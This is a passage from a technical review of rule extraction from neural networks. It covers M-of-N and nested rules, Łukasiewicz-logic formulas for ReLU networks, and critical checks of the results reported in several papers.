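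A longer example has weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a threshold of 1. Without x1, the other weights add up to only 0.8, so x1 is necessary, and the remaining threshold is 0.5. Without x2, the last four weights add up to only 0.4, so x2 is also necessary, and the remaining threshold is 0.1. Any one of the last four inputs reaches that alone. The formula is therefore "x1 and x2 and (x3 or x4 or x5 or x6)", which has six literals. Liu and colleagues report that Tsukimoto's algorithm gives four terms of three literals each, twelve in total, because a DNF has to repeat x1 and x2 in every term.

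When no nested formula exists, the algorithm checks for an M-of-N rule over all the inputs. Such a rule fits if the M smallest weights add up to at least the threshold and the M - 1 largest add up to less. For example, suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. The two smallest weights add up to 0.8 and the largest alone is below it, so the formula is "at least two of five". Tsukimoto's algorithm gives the equivalent DNF, which has ten terms.

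If that check also fails, the algorithm splits on x1, the input with the largest weight. Either x1 is on and the other inputs need to reach only the threshold minus w1, or the other inputs reach the full threshold without x1. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on both cases. Each split can lead to two more, so in the worst case both the running time and the length of the formula grow exponentially.

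Liu and colleagues show how this can go wrong with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. Any three of the first six inputs add up to at least 30, and any two of them plus the last add up to at most 24. The neuron therefore fires exactly when at least three of the first six inputs are on, and the last input never matters. But the check for an M-of-N rule covers all seven inputs. It fails for M = 3 because the three smallest weights, 10, 10 and 1, add up to only 21, and it fails for M = 4 because the three largest weights already reach the threshold. So the algorithm splits repeatedly and returns an exact formula with 34 literals instead of six.

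They suggest also trying a split on the smallest weight and keeping the shorter result, which takes more time. Here that would give "at least three of the first six, or x7 and at least three of the first six", whose second half is redundant. Weight templates find the short rule directly. In the -1 and +1 coding, the neuron has weights 6, 5.5, 5.5, 5, 5, 5 and 0.5 and bias 3.5, and the nearest template is "at least three of the first six", with a leftover error of 2.2%. The approximate method finds the short exact rule because it can ignore the smallest weight, which the exact method has to account for.

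How often real neurons compute nested functions is an open question. Liu and colleagues give bounds on how many functions a threshold neuron can compute and how many of those are nested. For 30 inputs, the bounds imply that fewer than one in 10^77 of these functions are nested. But training doesn't pick functions at random, and Liu and colleagues cite reports that many rules in biology are nested.

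### What substitution does to length

All three methods can handle hidden layers by substituting one layer's formulas into the next. If the output formula contains K literals and each stands for a hidden neuron with a formula of length L, the result has K × L literals before simplification. Suppose every neuron in a network computes "at least two of three" on outputs of the layer below. With M-of-N rules, the formula has 3 literals for one layer, 9 for two and 59,049 for ten. If each neuron's rule is instead written as a DNF, which takes six literals, the formula for ten layers has about 60 million.

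The network need not be large, because it computes each neuron's output once and passes it to every later neuron that needs it, whereas a formula has to repeat the whole expression at each use. Boolean circuits can also reuse results. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that circuits convert efficiently to and from threshold networks whose weights and biases are all -1, 0 or 1. One way to keep an extracted description short is therefore to refer to hidden neurons by names such as h1 and h2 instead of writing out their formulas. This works when a reader can say what h1 stands for, as with "at least two" in the six-attribute problem.

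Requiring DNF can make the growth much worse. Suppose ten hidden neurons each compute "a and b" for their own pair of inputs, and the output neuron outputs 1 only when all ten are off. With brackets, the formula is "not (a1 and b1) and ... and not (a10 and b10)", which has 20 literals. The DNF needs a separate term for every way of choosing "not a" or "not b" from each pair, which makes 1,024 terms of ten literals, none of them redundant. With a limit of three literals per term, Tsukimoto's algorithm would find no terms for the output neuron, so its formula would be "never", which is right on 94% of the rows.

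Substitution sometimes shortens a formula, as it does for the network in Tsukimoto's patent that learned "x or y, but not both". The output neuron has weights 5.22, 5.24, -4.88 and 0.31 and bias -2.19. Its exact formula is "at least two of h1, h2, not h3", since the weight of 0.31 is too small to matter. After rounding, h1 is "x and not y", h2 is "y and not x", and h3 is always off. "Not h3" is therefore always true, so the output needs only one of h1 and h2 to be true, and the network's formula becomes "(x and not y) or (y and not x)". Tsukimoto used such results to find unnecessary neurons, and this network still works without the third and fourth hidden neurons.

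### Limiting the length in practice

Liu and colleagues regard large formulas as inevitable for some networks if the rules have to be exact. For networks with hidden layers, they therefore stop at terms of three literals and accept an approximation. For example, if a neuron outputs 1 when 5·x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 + 2·x4 + 2·x5 ≥ 10, the limited algorithm returns

x1 and ((x2 and (x3 or x4 or x5)) or (x3 and (x4 or x5))).

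It drops only the term "x2 and x3 and x4 and x5", so it is wrong on one of the 32 rows, the one where x1 is off and the other four inputs are on.

They tested this on three network designs with up to three hidden layers. The first task was to recover a known rule about the cell cycle from 16,384 random samples, with five relevant inputs and ten irrelevant ones. All three networks gave the correct rule. On the voting data, all three gave the same formula Tsukimoto had found. On the mushroom data, all three gave "the spore print is not green, and the smell is almond, anise or nothing", which has four literals and is right on 99.7% of the 5,644 mushrooms. Ishikawa's earlier formula has seven literals and is right on all of them.

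These are good results, but the percentages measure accuracy, not fidelity. Because the networks fit their training data closely, fidelity on that data should be similar. The percentages don't measure whether formula and network agree on input combinations that never occur in the data.

The mushroom formula also depended on when training stopped. Liu and colleagues trained one of the designs further and extracted a formula at several points. At training losses (the error that training reduces) of 0.0228 and 0.00258, they got the same four literals. At 0.00086 they got more than 20, even with the limit of three literals per term. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the network had begun to fit chance patterns in the data, and recommend choosing carefully when to stop. This advice helps someone who is still training a network and can choose one that is easy to describe, but not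 someone who has to explain a network already in use, because if that network is overfitted, a faithful formula has to include the chance patterns too.

### When one neuron is not one idea

In 1994, Sebastian Thrun objected that turning each neuron into a rule works well only if the network has few connections and its neurons output values close to 0 or 1. Researchers often had to train or design networks specially to meet these conditions, so the approach did not carry over to arbitrary networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) notes that even recent layer-by-layer methods typically handle only very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

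A different difficulty is that a network can spread one condition, such as "x1 and x2", over several neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on Boolean formulas and found that the networks often did this, and that each neuron took part in several conditions. Suppose one neuron is on when at least two of x1, x2, x3 and x4 are on, and another when at least two of x1, x2, x5 and x6 are. If no more than two inputs are ever on at once, both neurons are on exactly when x1 and x2 are. Reading the neurons separately gives two correct M-of-N rules with eight literals between them, but neither rule shows that the two neurons together detect "x1 and x2".

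Adler and colleagues look instead for groups of neurons that share the same inputs, using only whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. For networks that had learned DNF formulas without negation, they recovered the full computation from the weights alone. Most of their evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer. They found that accuracy broke down as the formulas grew, which they attribute to a limit on how many of these overlapping groups fit into a network of a given size.

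## Rounding a network into fuzzy connectives

A yes-or-no rule describes a neuron badly if the neuron often outputs values like 0.6. Łukasiewicz logic can handle such outputs because its truth values run from 0 to 1 and its connectives are sums clipped to that range. A clipped neuron with suitable whole-number weights is already one of these connectives, so its formula also holds for fractional inputs. Ordinary training produces weights like 0.83 and -0.41, so the weights have to be rounded instead of the outputs.

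### The connectives

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave his name to the logic, which has four basic connectives:

- "not x" is 1 - x
- "x and y" is max(0, x + y - 1)
- "x or y" is min(1, x + y)
- "x implies y" is min(1, 1 - x + y), which is the same as "not x or y"

For inputs of 0 and 1, these are the ordinary Boolean connectives. For fractional inputs, "and" adds up how far each input falls short of 1. If x falls short by 0.2 and y by 0.3, then "x and y" falls short by 0.5. Five statements that are each 0.8 true are therefore completely false when joined by "and". Repeating a fractional input also lowers the value, so "x and x" is only 0.4 when x is 0.7.

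Other fuzzy logics define "and" as the product of x and y, or as the smaller of the two. Łukasiewicz's version suits neurons because it involves only adding and clipping. His logic can also express the smaller of two values as "x and (x implies y)". With x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the implication is 0.7, so the whole formula is 0.8 + 0.7 - 1 = 0.5.

### When a neuron is a connective

Consider a clipped neuron whose weights are all -1, 0 or 1. Inputs with weight 0 have no effect. Let p be the number of inputs with weight 1, n the number with weight -1, and b the bias. Leandro, building on work by Castro and Trillas, gives two conditions:

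- If b = 1 - p, the neuron is the "and" of its literals.
- If b = n, the neuron is the "or" of its literals.

Inputs with weight -1 appear negated in the formula. To see why the conditions work, let s be the sum of the literals' truth values. Each of the n negated inputs contributes 1 - x to s rather than -x, so s is the weighted sum plus n. The "or" of the literals is min(1, s), which adds n to the weighted sum. The "and" of the p + n literals is max(0, s - (p + n - 1)), which adds 1 - p to the weighted sum.

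The neuron clip(x1 + x2 - x3 - 1) has p = 2 and n = 1, and its bias equals 1 - p, so it should be "x1 and x2 and not x3". For inputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the neuron outputs 0.4. In the formula, "x1 and x2" is 0.7 and "not x3" is 0.7, and combining them with "and" also gives 0.4. If the bias is 1 instead, it equals n, and the neuron should be "x1 or x2 or not x3". For inputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.7, and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

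A whole-number bias below 1 - p makes the output always 0, and one above n makes it always 1. Of the p + n whole-number biases left, only the lowest and the highest give a connective. On yes-or-no inputs, a neuron with bias b is true when at least M = n + 1 - b of its literals are true, so the biases in between give M-of-N rules. A ten-input neuron has eight of these in-between biases, and a two-input neuron has none. The smallest case has three inputs, as in clip(-x1 + x2 + x3). Its bias is 0, halfway between the -1 that would make it an "and" and the 1 that would make it an "or".

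### Splitting the neurons that fit neither condition

For these neurons, Leandro uses a rewriting rule that moves some of the inputs into a new neuron, feeds that neuron's output into the original one with weight 1, and divides the bias between the two. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a tree of two-input neurons. The rule rejects any split in which either neuron has a constant output.

Suppose the rule moves x2 and x3 out of clip(-x1 + x2 + x3). The two biases must add up to 0, which gives four splits to consider:

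- With a bias of 0, the new neuron is "x2 or x3", and the whole is "not x1 and (x2 or x3)".
- With a bias of -1, the new neuron is "x2 and x3", and the whole is "not x1 or (x2 and x3)".
- With a bias of 1, the new neuron always outputs 1, and the whole always outputs 0.
- With a bias of -2, the new neuron always outputs 0, and the whole always outputs 1.

The ban on constants removes the last two, "never" and "always", which would otherwise be candidates for every neuron of this kind. On a full truth table with equally common rows, the ban doesn't change the result, because some other candidate is always closer than either constant. On real data, a neuron may be off in nearly every case, and "never" could then be the closest formula if constants were allowed.

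The bias also determines how many times each connective appears. A neuron that needs M of its N literals becomes a formula with M - 1 "ands" and N - M "ors", however the rule splits it, because each "and" lowers the total bias by 1 compared with an "or" on the same inputs. For example, "at least four of five" always becomes three "ands" and one "or". The candidate formulas differ only in how they group the literals, whereas the neuron treats all its literals alike, so the three tied loan formulas could each mislead in a different way.

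The procedure keeps the candidate closest to the original neuron. The papers report closeness as λ, which is the mean absolute error (0 is best) in Leandro's *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction* but exp(-error) (1 is best) in Leandro's *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics* and in the 2026 paper. The tied candidates have a λ of 0.125 on the first scale and 0.883 on the second.

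A poor match at one neuron does not always make the whole formula much less accurate. In one of Leandro's older networks, which classified all 8,124 mushrooms in a dataset correctly, the best candidate for one hidden neuron had an average error of 0.073, but the complete formula misclassified only 40 mushrooms. In another network, a hidden neuron's replacement had an error of 0.067, and the final answers did not change.

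A 1951 theorem by Robert McNaughton, which the 2026 paper cites, implies that each neuron that fits neither condition still has an exact formula in Łukasiewicz logic. The formula has to use some inputs more than once, and it may be long. Leandro calls these neurons "unrepresentable" and concludes that these networks can express more than Łukasiewicz logic can, which is too strong.

### Three ways to get whole-number weights

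All of this requires weights of -1, 0 or 1. Leandro uses the term "crystallization" for driving the weights to these values. The 2026 paper measures how far a network is from being crystallized by summing the squared distances from its weights to their nearest whole numbers, and it counts the network as crystallized when the sum is below 0.001.

Rounding everything at once can destroy what the network has learned, so Leandro applies a smoothing function during the last 15% of training. It changes a weight w between 0 and 1 into cos^k((1 - w)·90°), with k rising from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, and treats negative weights symmetrically. The paper's description of this as a pull towards the nearest whole number holds only for k = 2, which turns 0.6 into 0.65 and 0.9 into 0.98. Larger values of k favour 0. One pass through the schedule takes 0.6 to 0.65, then 0.54, then 0.10 and then 0, even though 0.6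 is nearer to 1. Unless training pushes the weight back up, the network loses that connection.

The paper compares three training methods that use this schedule.

**Levenberg-Marquardt with residual connections.** The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm changes the weights by

Δw = -(JᵀJ + μI)⁻¹Jᵀe,

where e lists the network's errors, J records how much each weight affects each error, I is the identity matrix, and μ is a damping factor that keeps the steps short. Leandro's older version multiplied μ by the diagonal of JᵀJ instead of by I. Those diagonal entries shrink when the weights are near 0, so the damping almost vanished, and Leandro reports steps of size 47 for weights of size 0.1.

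A residual connection adds a layer's input, h, to its output, F. The neuron that merges the two has two inputs, both with weight 1. A bias of -1 makes it an "and", a bias of 0 makes it an "or", and any other whole number makes it constant. The bias therefore determines whether the block computes "F and h" or "F or h", but F may still come from neurons that fit no connective. This is a weaker guarantee than the interpretability at any depth that Leandro claims.

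**Straight-through estimation.** The network keeps a real-valued copy of each weight but computes with a rounded one, which is 0 if the copy lies between -1/3 and 1/3 and otherwise -1 or 1. Rounding has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method updates the real-valued copies as if no rounding had taken place. The final weights are always whole numbers. This rule also differs from rounding to the nearest whole number, because it turns 0.4 into 1 instead of 0.

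**Proximal regularization.** For the first 65% of training, this method only reduces the prediction error. It then adds two penalties. The first is proportional to the absolute value of each weight and pulls it towards 0. The second is proportional to w²(1 - w²), which is zero at -1, 0 and 1 and highest at about ±0.71. The second penalty has a well only at 0, although Leandro describes one around each of the three whole numbers. At 1 the penalty is still falling, so a weight above 0.71 can slide past 1 until the final step cuts it back. Both penalties pull a positive weight below 0.71 towards 0. This helps explain why the method produces such short formulas and often ends with networks that give the same answer for every input.

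### What sixty trials per method produced

Leandro tested the methods on six datasets from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository, running ten trials per method on each dataset with different random starting weights. The table gives the average test accuracy and standard deviation, in percent. The last column shows how many Levenberg-Marquardt trials crystallized. The other two methods crystallized in every trial.

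| Dataset | Levenberg-Marquardt, residual | Straight-through | Proximal | Levenberg-Marquardt trials crystallized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 66.8 ± 2.8 | 66.5 ± 4.0 | 66.0 ± 0.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Heart Disease | 57.0 ± 13.5 | 60.7 ± 10.1 | 60.0 ± 0.0 | 9 of 10 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5 ± 21.8 | 60.0 ± 12.5 | 55.8 ± 12.5 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1 ± 24.3 | 70.4 ± 7.0 | 67.1 ± 0.0 | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4 ± 21.2 | 63.2 ± 16.1 | 47.2 ± 0.0 | 10 of 10 |
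| Breast Cancer | 63.2 ± 0.0 | 57.2 ± 12.0 | 63.2 ± 0.0 | 0 of 10 |

No Levenberg-Marquardt network crystallized on Breast Cancer, so the 63.2% in that row comes from networks with fractional weights and has no corresponding formula. Residual connections did help on Heart Disease, where the same algorithm without them crystallized in none of ten trials.

A network can crystallize without learning to classify well. On MONK-3, all ten Levenberg-Marquardt networks crystallized, but they averaged only 71.4% accuracy. Leandro's abstract says straight-through estimation had the best overall accuracy, but that method's average over the six datasets is 63.0%, the same as Levenberg-Marquardt's. Without Breast Cancer, straight-through estimation leads by about one point, which means little when accuracy varies this much between trials. The paper also calls Levenberg-Marquardt's lead over straight-through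 estimation on MONK-3 statistically significant, but the tests it lists for that dataset compare each of these methods only with the proximal one.

These accuracies are low. On five of the datasets, the proximal method's networks gave one constant answer in every trial, and on Mushroom, Heart Disease and MONK-2 the other methods' average accuracies are within about four points of what a constant answer achieves. Yet the four-literal formula of Liu and colleagues is 99.7% accurate on a version of the Mushroom data.

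The MONK datasets allow a more direct comparison. In *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991), researchers tested their own learning programs on three artificial tasks, each with a fixed training set. An ordinary neural network scored 100% on MONK-1 and MONK-2 and 93.1% on MONK-3.

The gap on MONK-1 comes from the training methods, not the logic. The task describes robots, and its rule is "the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red". There are three shapes, so one "and" neuron per shape and a final "or" neuron would compute the rule exactly with weights of 0 and 1. The training methods failed to find these weights most of the time. They also often failed on simpler targets. When Leandro generated truth tables from known formulas, Levenberg-Marquardt recovered "x1 and (x3 implies x6)" exactly in one trial out of ten, and "(x4 implies x6) and (x6 implies x2)"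 in five.

Leandro's older procedure did better on such tables by discarding failures. If a network trained or crystallized badly, the program started another, and after enough failures it tried a larger one. Leandro recovered a six-variable formula with four implications this way from a table of 4,096 rows. The same approach would take little time with the 2026 methods, whose trials averaged less than 1.3 seconds. Someone could run hundreds of trials and keep the best result, as long as they used separate data to choose it and to report its accuracy.

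### The clause missing from the robot formula

Leandro's main example of an exact formula comes from one Levenberg-Marquardt trial on MONK-3. After six iterations the network crystallized into

not (body shape or jacket colour),

which is right on 97.2% of the test set. The formula isn't readable as printed, because a body shape is neither true nor false. In the dataset a robot's body is round, square or octagonal, and its jacket is red, yellow, green or blue. The accuracy fits if the two variables stand for "the body is octagonal" and "the jacket is blue". The formula then accepts every robot whose body isn't octagonal and whose jacket isn't blue.

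Leandro states that this captures the true rule and that the remaining 2.8% are wrong labels, caused by noise in the data. Both statements are mistaken. Thrun and colleagues give the true rule as

(the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword) or (the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal).

Leandro's formula is the second half. The first half changes the result only for robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, which the second half rejects. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 such robots among the 432 possible ones, because head shape can take three values and a robot may or may not smile or wear a tie. The formula gets only these 12 wrong, so its accuracy is 420 out of 432, or 97.2%.

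Noise can't be the reason, because the test set consists of all 432 robots with their correct labels. Thrun and colleagues put the noise in the training set, where six of the 122 examples have the wrong label. The dataset's documentation, reproduced in Hugging Face's *The Monk's Problems* (1992), likewise mentions "5% class noise added to the training set". One of the 1991 programs, AQ14-NT, found both halves of the rule and classified all 432 robots correctly. Another, AQ17-FCLS, found only the half that Leandro's network found and also scored 97.2%.

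A learning method that tolerates noise could easily lose the missing clause. A third program from 1991 produced a separate rule for octagonal robots with a sword and a green or blue jacket, and that rule covered only three training examples, half the number that were mislabelled.

Adding the missing clause would lengthen the formula from two literals to four and raise accuracy by 2.8 points, so the short formula is an excellent approximation by most measures of distance. But it is consistently wrong about octagonal robots with a green jacket and a sword, and a reader who accepts the explanation about noise has no reason to look for a pattern. Measuring fidelity wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the network had already lost the clause during training and the formula matches it perfectly on these robots.

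The printed formula matches the network exactly only on yes-or-no inputs. If y stands for "the body is octagonal or the jacket is blue", the network's merge neuron computes "y and y", and the output neuron negates the result. For y = 0.5, "y and y" is 0 and the network outputs 1, while the printed formula gives 0.5. Simplifying "y and y" to y is harmless for MONK-3, where every input is 0 or 1, but would be an error for graded measurements.

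### A heart-disease formula worked by hand

Leandro's other main example does use graded measurements, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One proximal trial on the Heart Disease data produced a formula with five of the 22 available features. Moving the negations inwards makes it easier to read:

disease = (BP or ST or V) and (not HR or V or C)

BP is resting blood pressure, ST is ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise, V is the number of affected major vessels, HR is the highest heart rate reached, and C is 1 if the chest pain type is "asymptomatic" and 0 otherwise. An output above 0.5 counts as disease.

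One patient in the paper has BP = 0.27, ST = 0, V = 0, HR = 0.79 and C = 0. The first bracket is 0.27 + 0 + 0 = 0.27. The second is 0.21 + 0 + 0 = 0.21, since "not HR" is 1 - 0.79. Joining them with "and" gives max(0, 0.27 + 0.21 - 1) = 0, so the formula correctly classifies the patient as healthy.

Leandro argues that a clinician who knows the definition of "and" can check any case this way. The arithmetic is easy, but the familiar words can mislead. If the same patient had one affected vessel out of three (V = 0.33), the brackets would rise to about 0.60 and 0.54. Both are more true than false, so someone reading "and" in the ordinary way would expect a diagnosis of disease. But the formula gives about 0.15, still well inside the healthy range. With two affected vessels it gives about 0.81, and the diagnosis changes to disease.

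Leandro defines V as the number of major vessels that have narrowed by more than 50%, but the UCI Machine Learning Repository's documentation defines it as the number of major vessels that show up in colour under fluoroscopy, a kind of live X-ray. The dataset defines the diagnosis by 50% narrowing, so anyone relying on Leandro's definition would think that the formula predicts the disease partly from the disease itself.

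The reported performance is harder to accept. Leandro reports that the formula was 85.0% accurate on 61 test patients, 37 of them healthy, and that it correctly identified 21 of the 24 with the disease and 83.3% of the healthy ones. But no whole number of people out of 37 gives 83.3%. The figures would fit 60 patients, 36 of them healthy, if the formula classified 30 of those 36 and 51 of all 60 correctly.

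The formula's 85% accuracy conflicts more seriously with the paper's own table of results, where the proximal method has an accuracy of 60.0% on Heart Disease, with a standard deviation of zero over ten trials. That is 36 out of 60, the score for calling everyone healthy. If one of the ten trials had reached 85%, the standard deviation would not be zero. So either the formula comes from a trial outside the ten, or one of the two results is wrong. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 85% is weak evidence for what the method can do.

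## Exact fuzzy formulas and how long they become

McNaughton's theorem guarantees an exact formula even for the neurons that Leandro only approximates. It also applies beyond single neurons, because it describes every function that a Łukasiewicz formula can express.

### What Łukasiewicz formulas can express

McNaughton proved that a function whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1 has a Łukasiewicz formula exactly when it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. Each piece has the form m1·x1 + ... + mn·xn + b, where m1, ..., mn and b are integers. For example, "x or x" is min(1, 2x), which rises with slope 2 until x = 0.5 and then stays at 1. No formula expresses x/2 or the constant 0.5, because 1/2 is not an integer.

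ReLU networks with integer weights and biases express the same functions as formulas in Łukasiewicz logic, as long as the networks' output stays between 0 and 1. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, prove this by showing how to convert formulas into networks and networks into formulas. To turn a formula into a network, they build each connective from weighted sums and ReLUs, so that "x and y" becomes ReLU(x + y - 1) and "x or y" becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - x - y). They then connect these pieces in the order the formula uses them.

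In the other direction, a whole-number weighted sum of functions that meet McNaughton's conditions still has no jumps, and its linear pieces still have whole-number coefficients. A ReLU replaces negative values with 0, which preserves both properties. The network's function therefore has a formula, but the theorem does not provide a way to derive one from the network. Two older methods construct formulas from the function itself, but only when it has a single input. Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm works from the network and handles any number of inputs.

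### Peeling off one unit of weight at a time

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace each ReLU with clipped neurons. Since the network's inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum entering each ReLU has a maximum. If the maximum is at most 1, the ReLU and the clipped line agree. If it is larger, the algorithm uses ReLU(t) = clip(t) + clip(t - 1) + clip(t - 2) + ..., with enough parts to reach the maximum. For t = 1.6, the parts are 1 and 0.6.
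2. Find a formula for each clipped neuron.
3. Substitute the formulas into each other, layer by layer.

The second step relies on an identity that lowers one weight by 1. Let f be a neuron's weighted sum including the bias, let x1 be an input with a positive weight, and let g = f - x1. Then

clip(f) = (clip(g) or x1) and clip(g + 1).

If g is between 0 and 1, the part after "and" equals 1, and the bracket equals min(1, g + x1), which is clip(f). If g is between -1 and 0, the bracket equals x1 and the other part equals g + 1, so joining them with "and" gives max(0, x1 + g), which is also clip(f). If g is above 1, both sides are 1, and if g is below -1, both are 0. For an input with a negative weight, the algorithm first flips the signs using clip(f) = not clip(1 - f). It repeats these steps until only constants and single literals remain.

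Zhang and Bölcskei work through the neuron clip(x1 - x2 + x3 - 1):

1. Peeling off x1 gives (clip(-x2 + x3 - 1) or x1) and clip(-x2 + x3).
2. The sum -x2 + x3 - 1 is never above 0, so the first clip is always 0. The bracket is then "0 or x1", or simply x1, which leaves x1 and clip(-x2 + x3).
3. Peeling x3 off the remaining neuron gives (clip(-x2) or x3) and clip(1 - x2). Here clip(-x2) is always 0 and clip(1 - x2) is "not x2", so this part is "x3 and not x2".

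The formula is "x1 and (x3 and not x2)". Leandro's condition for an "and" gives the same answer immediately, because the neuron has two weights of 1 and a bias of -1. The algorithm is more useful for the loan neuron, clip(-x1 + x2 + x3), which meets neither of Leandro's conditions. Peeling off x2 gives

((x3 and not x1) or x2) and (x3 or not x1).

With the loan variables, this formula is "((J and not D) or G) and (J or not D)". It has five literals and matches the neuron for fractional inputs too. If all three inputs are 0.5, the neuron and the formula both give 0.5, while the earlier six-literal DNF gives 0 with Łukasiewicz connectives. But "at least two of not D, G, J" is easier to understand, because the exact formula doesn't show clearly that the three conditions count equally.

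### How long one neuron's formula can be

Let m be the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights, excluding the bias. Each peeling step replaces the neuron with two neurons, each with a sum of m - 1, and adds one literal. The maximum formula length therefore roughly doubles each time m increases by 1. A neuron with m = 1 needs at most one literal, so the maximum is 3 literals for m = 2, 7 for m = 3, and 2^m - 1 in general, which is over a million for m = 20.

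Formulas are often shorter than the limit because many of the peeled neurons are constant. The neuron for "at least five of ten" has m = 10, so the limit is 1,023 literals, but peeling produces 461. That is fewer than the 1,260 in its DNF but far more than the ten in the M-of-N rule.

The limit applies to this procedure, not to the shortest possible formula. Zhang and Bölcskei cite a procedure by Aguzzoli for neurons with a single input, which produces formulas whose length grows only with the square of the weight.

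### Why a deep network gives a shorter formula

Zhang and Bölcskei show how much the network's layout matters with a function shaped like a hat. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. In clipped neurons it is clip(clip(2x) - clip(2x - 1)), and the algorithm gives the formula

(x or x) and not (x and x).

In ordinary logic this formula is a contradiction, and its value is 0 when x is 0 or 1. But at x = 0.5 it is completely true, so someone who knows only the everyday meaning of "and", "or" and "not" would misread it.

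Applying the hat to its own output s times gives a sawtooth with 2^s linear pieces. A deep network can compute it by repeating one small block s times. In the formula, each repetition replaces every x with a copy of the hat's four-literal formula, so the length is exactly 4^s.

A shallow network can compute the same sawtooth with one hidden layer of 2^s neurons. Each hidden neuron has a weight of 2^s, which goes into the exponent of the limit on formula length. According to Zhang and Bölcskei, the length of the resulting formula grows on the order of 2^(2^(s+1)). For s = 3, this growth rate, which is not an exact count, is 2^16, or 65,536, compared with 64 for the deep network. The table gives the lengths obtained by peeling off the inputs in order and dropping constants.

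| s | Linear pieces | Length from the deep network | Length from the shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 61 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 6,865 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | about 55 million |

At s = 3, the same algorithm extracts a formula about a hundred times longer from a shallow network than from a deep one that computes the same function. A long extracted formula is therefore weak evidence that the function itself is complicated.

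Some of the length is unavoidable, however. Each occurrence of x in a Łukasiewicz formula can add at most 1 to the slope, and the sawtooth has slopes of 2^s, so any formula for it needs at least 2^s literals. For s = 10, that minimum is 1,024, while the deep network's formula has just over a million literals.

### Tests on networks built from formulas

Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random one-variable formulas of lengths 4 to 14, with 500 runs for each length. They converted each formula into a deep network, extracted a formula from the network, and checked that it expressed the same function. On average, the extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. The same was true for formulas in three variables.

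Shallow networks and the two older methods gave longer formulas. The length of these formulas depended on how many times the function changes slope, a number that does not consistently increase with the length of the original formula.

In these tests, Zhang and Bölcskei built the networks from the formulas, connective by connective, instead of training them on data, and then extracted formulas from the networks. The layers of such a network already follow the brackets of a short formula, so the algorithm can recover it without adding much. Zhang and Bölcskei conclude that extraction from trained networks can preserve algebraic structure in the training data. That may be true, but only if training arranges the layers like a short formula, which they did not test. Leandro's trials on MONK-1 give reason to doubt it, because training usually failed to find a simple exact solution that existed.

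### Weights that are not whole numbers

A neuron with fractional weights, such as clip(0.83·x1 - 0.41·x2), has no exact Łukasiewicz formula, because its slopes are not whole numbers. Zhang and Bölcskei describe two ways to extend the logic so that it can express such neurons exactly.

The first adds division by whole numbers, which is enough for all rational weights. Since computers store weights with a finite number of digits, this covers any stored ReLU network in principle. The algorithm multiplies the neuron's sum by a common denominator, here 100, and splits the neuron into 100 clipped neurons with weights of 83 and -41. It finds a formula for each, divides every result by 100 and joins them with "or". But each new neuron has m = 124, so the length limit for each formula is about 2 × 10^37 literals.

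The second extension adds multiplication by any number between 0 and 1. The algorithm can then peel off a fractional weight in one step, and the neuron becomes

0.83·x1 and not 0.41·x2.

This formula has only two literals, but it contains the same two numbers as the neuron. It is exact because it expresses the neuron's own calculation in another notation. Both compute 0.83·x1 - 0.41·x2 and replace a negative result with 0.

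Such a formula can also be much longer than the neuron. With 20 inputs whose weights are all fractions below 1, peeling can produce up to 2^20 - 1 literals, each multiplied by one of the same 20 weights. These multipliers appear because exact extraction leaves the network unchanged and moves its weights into the formula. Crystallization avoids them by changing the network, which loses some accuracy.

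Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026), in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, use no multipliers and allow inputs and outputs outside the range from 0 to 1. They choose a number k large enough for the network and the range of inputs, and rescale each value x to (k + x)/(2k), so that -k becomes 0, 0 becomes 0.5 and k becomes 1.

After rescaling, plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot express x + y. If it could, replacing y with "not x", which now stands for -x, would give a formula for x - x, which is 0. Rescaling turns 0 into the constant 0.5, and by McNaughton's theorem no formula in plain Łukasiewicz logic can express that constant. Heiman and colleagues therefore use Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant for every fraction between 0 and 1. They prove that, with this rescaling, its formulas have the same expressive power as ReLU networks with rational weights.

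In their construction, weights become repetitions. One of their examples is the network

ReLU(-8·ReLU(4x + 8y - 5) + 2·ReLU(9x + 7y + 3) + 5),

which has nine weights and biases. A weight of 8 becomes a sum of eight copies, so x and y appear at least 8 × (4 + 8) + 2 × (9 + 7) = 128 times once the sums are written out. The result settles which functions the logic can express, but it does not make them easier to read. Heiman and colleagues mention explainability as a motivation for studying logics that are easy to process, and call it "debatable" whether fuzzy logic is one.

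### Different formulas for the same function

Two networks can compute the same function and still give different formulas. For the larger of two inputs, max(x1, x2), one network gives "x2 or (x1 and not x2)" and another gives "x1 or not (not x2 or x1)". Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, turn the first formula into the second in five steps. Each step applies an axiom of the logic, such as "not not x" = x, or the less obvious

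(x and not y) or y = (y and not x) or x.

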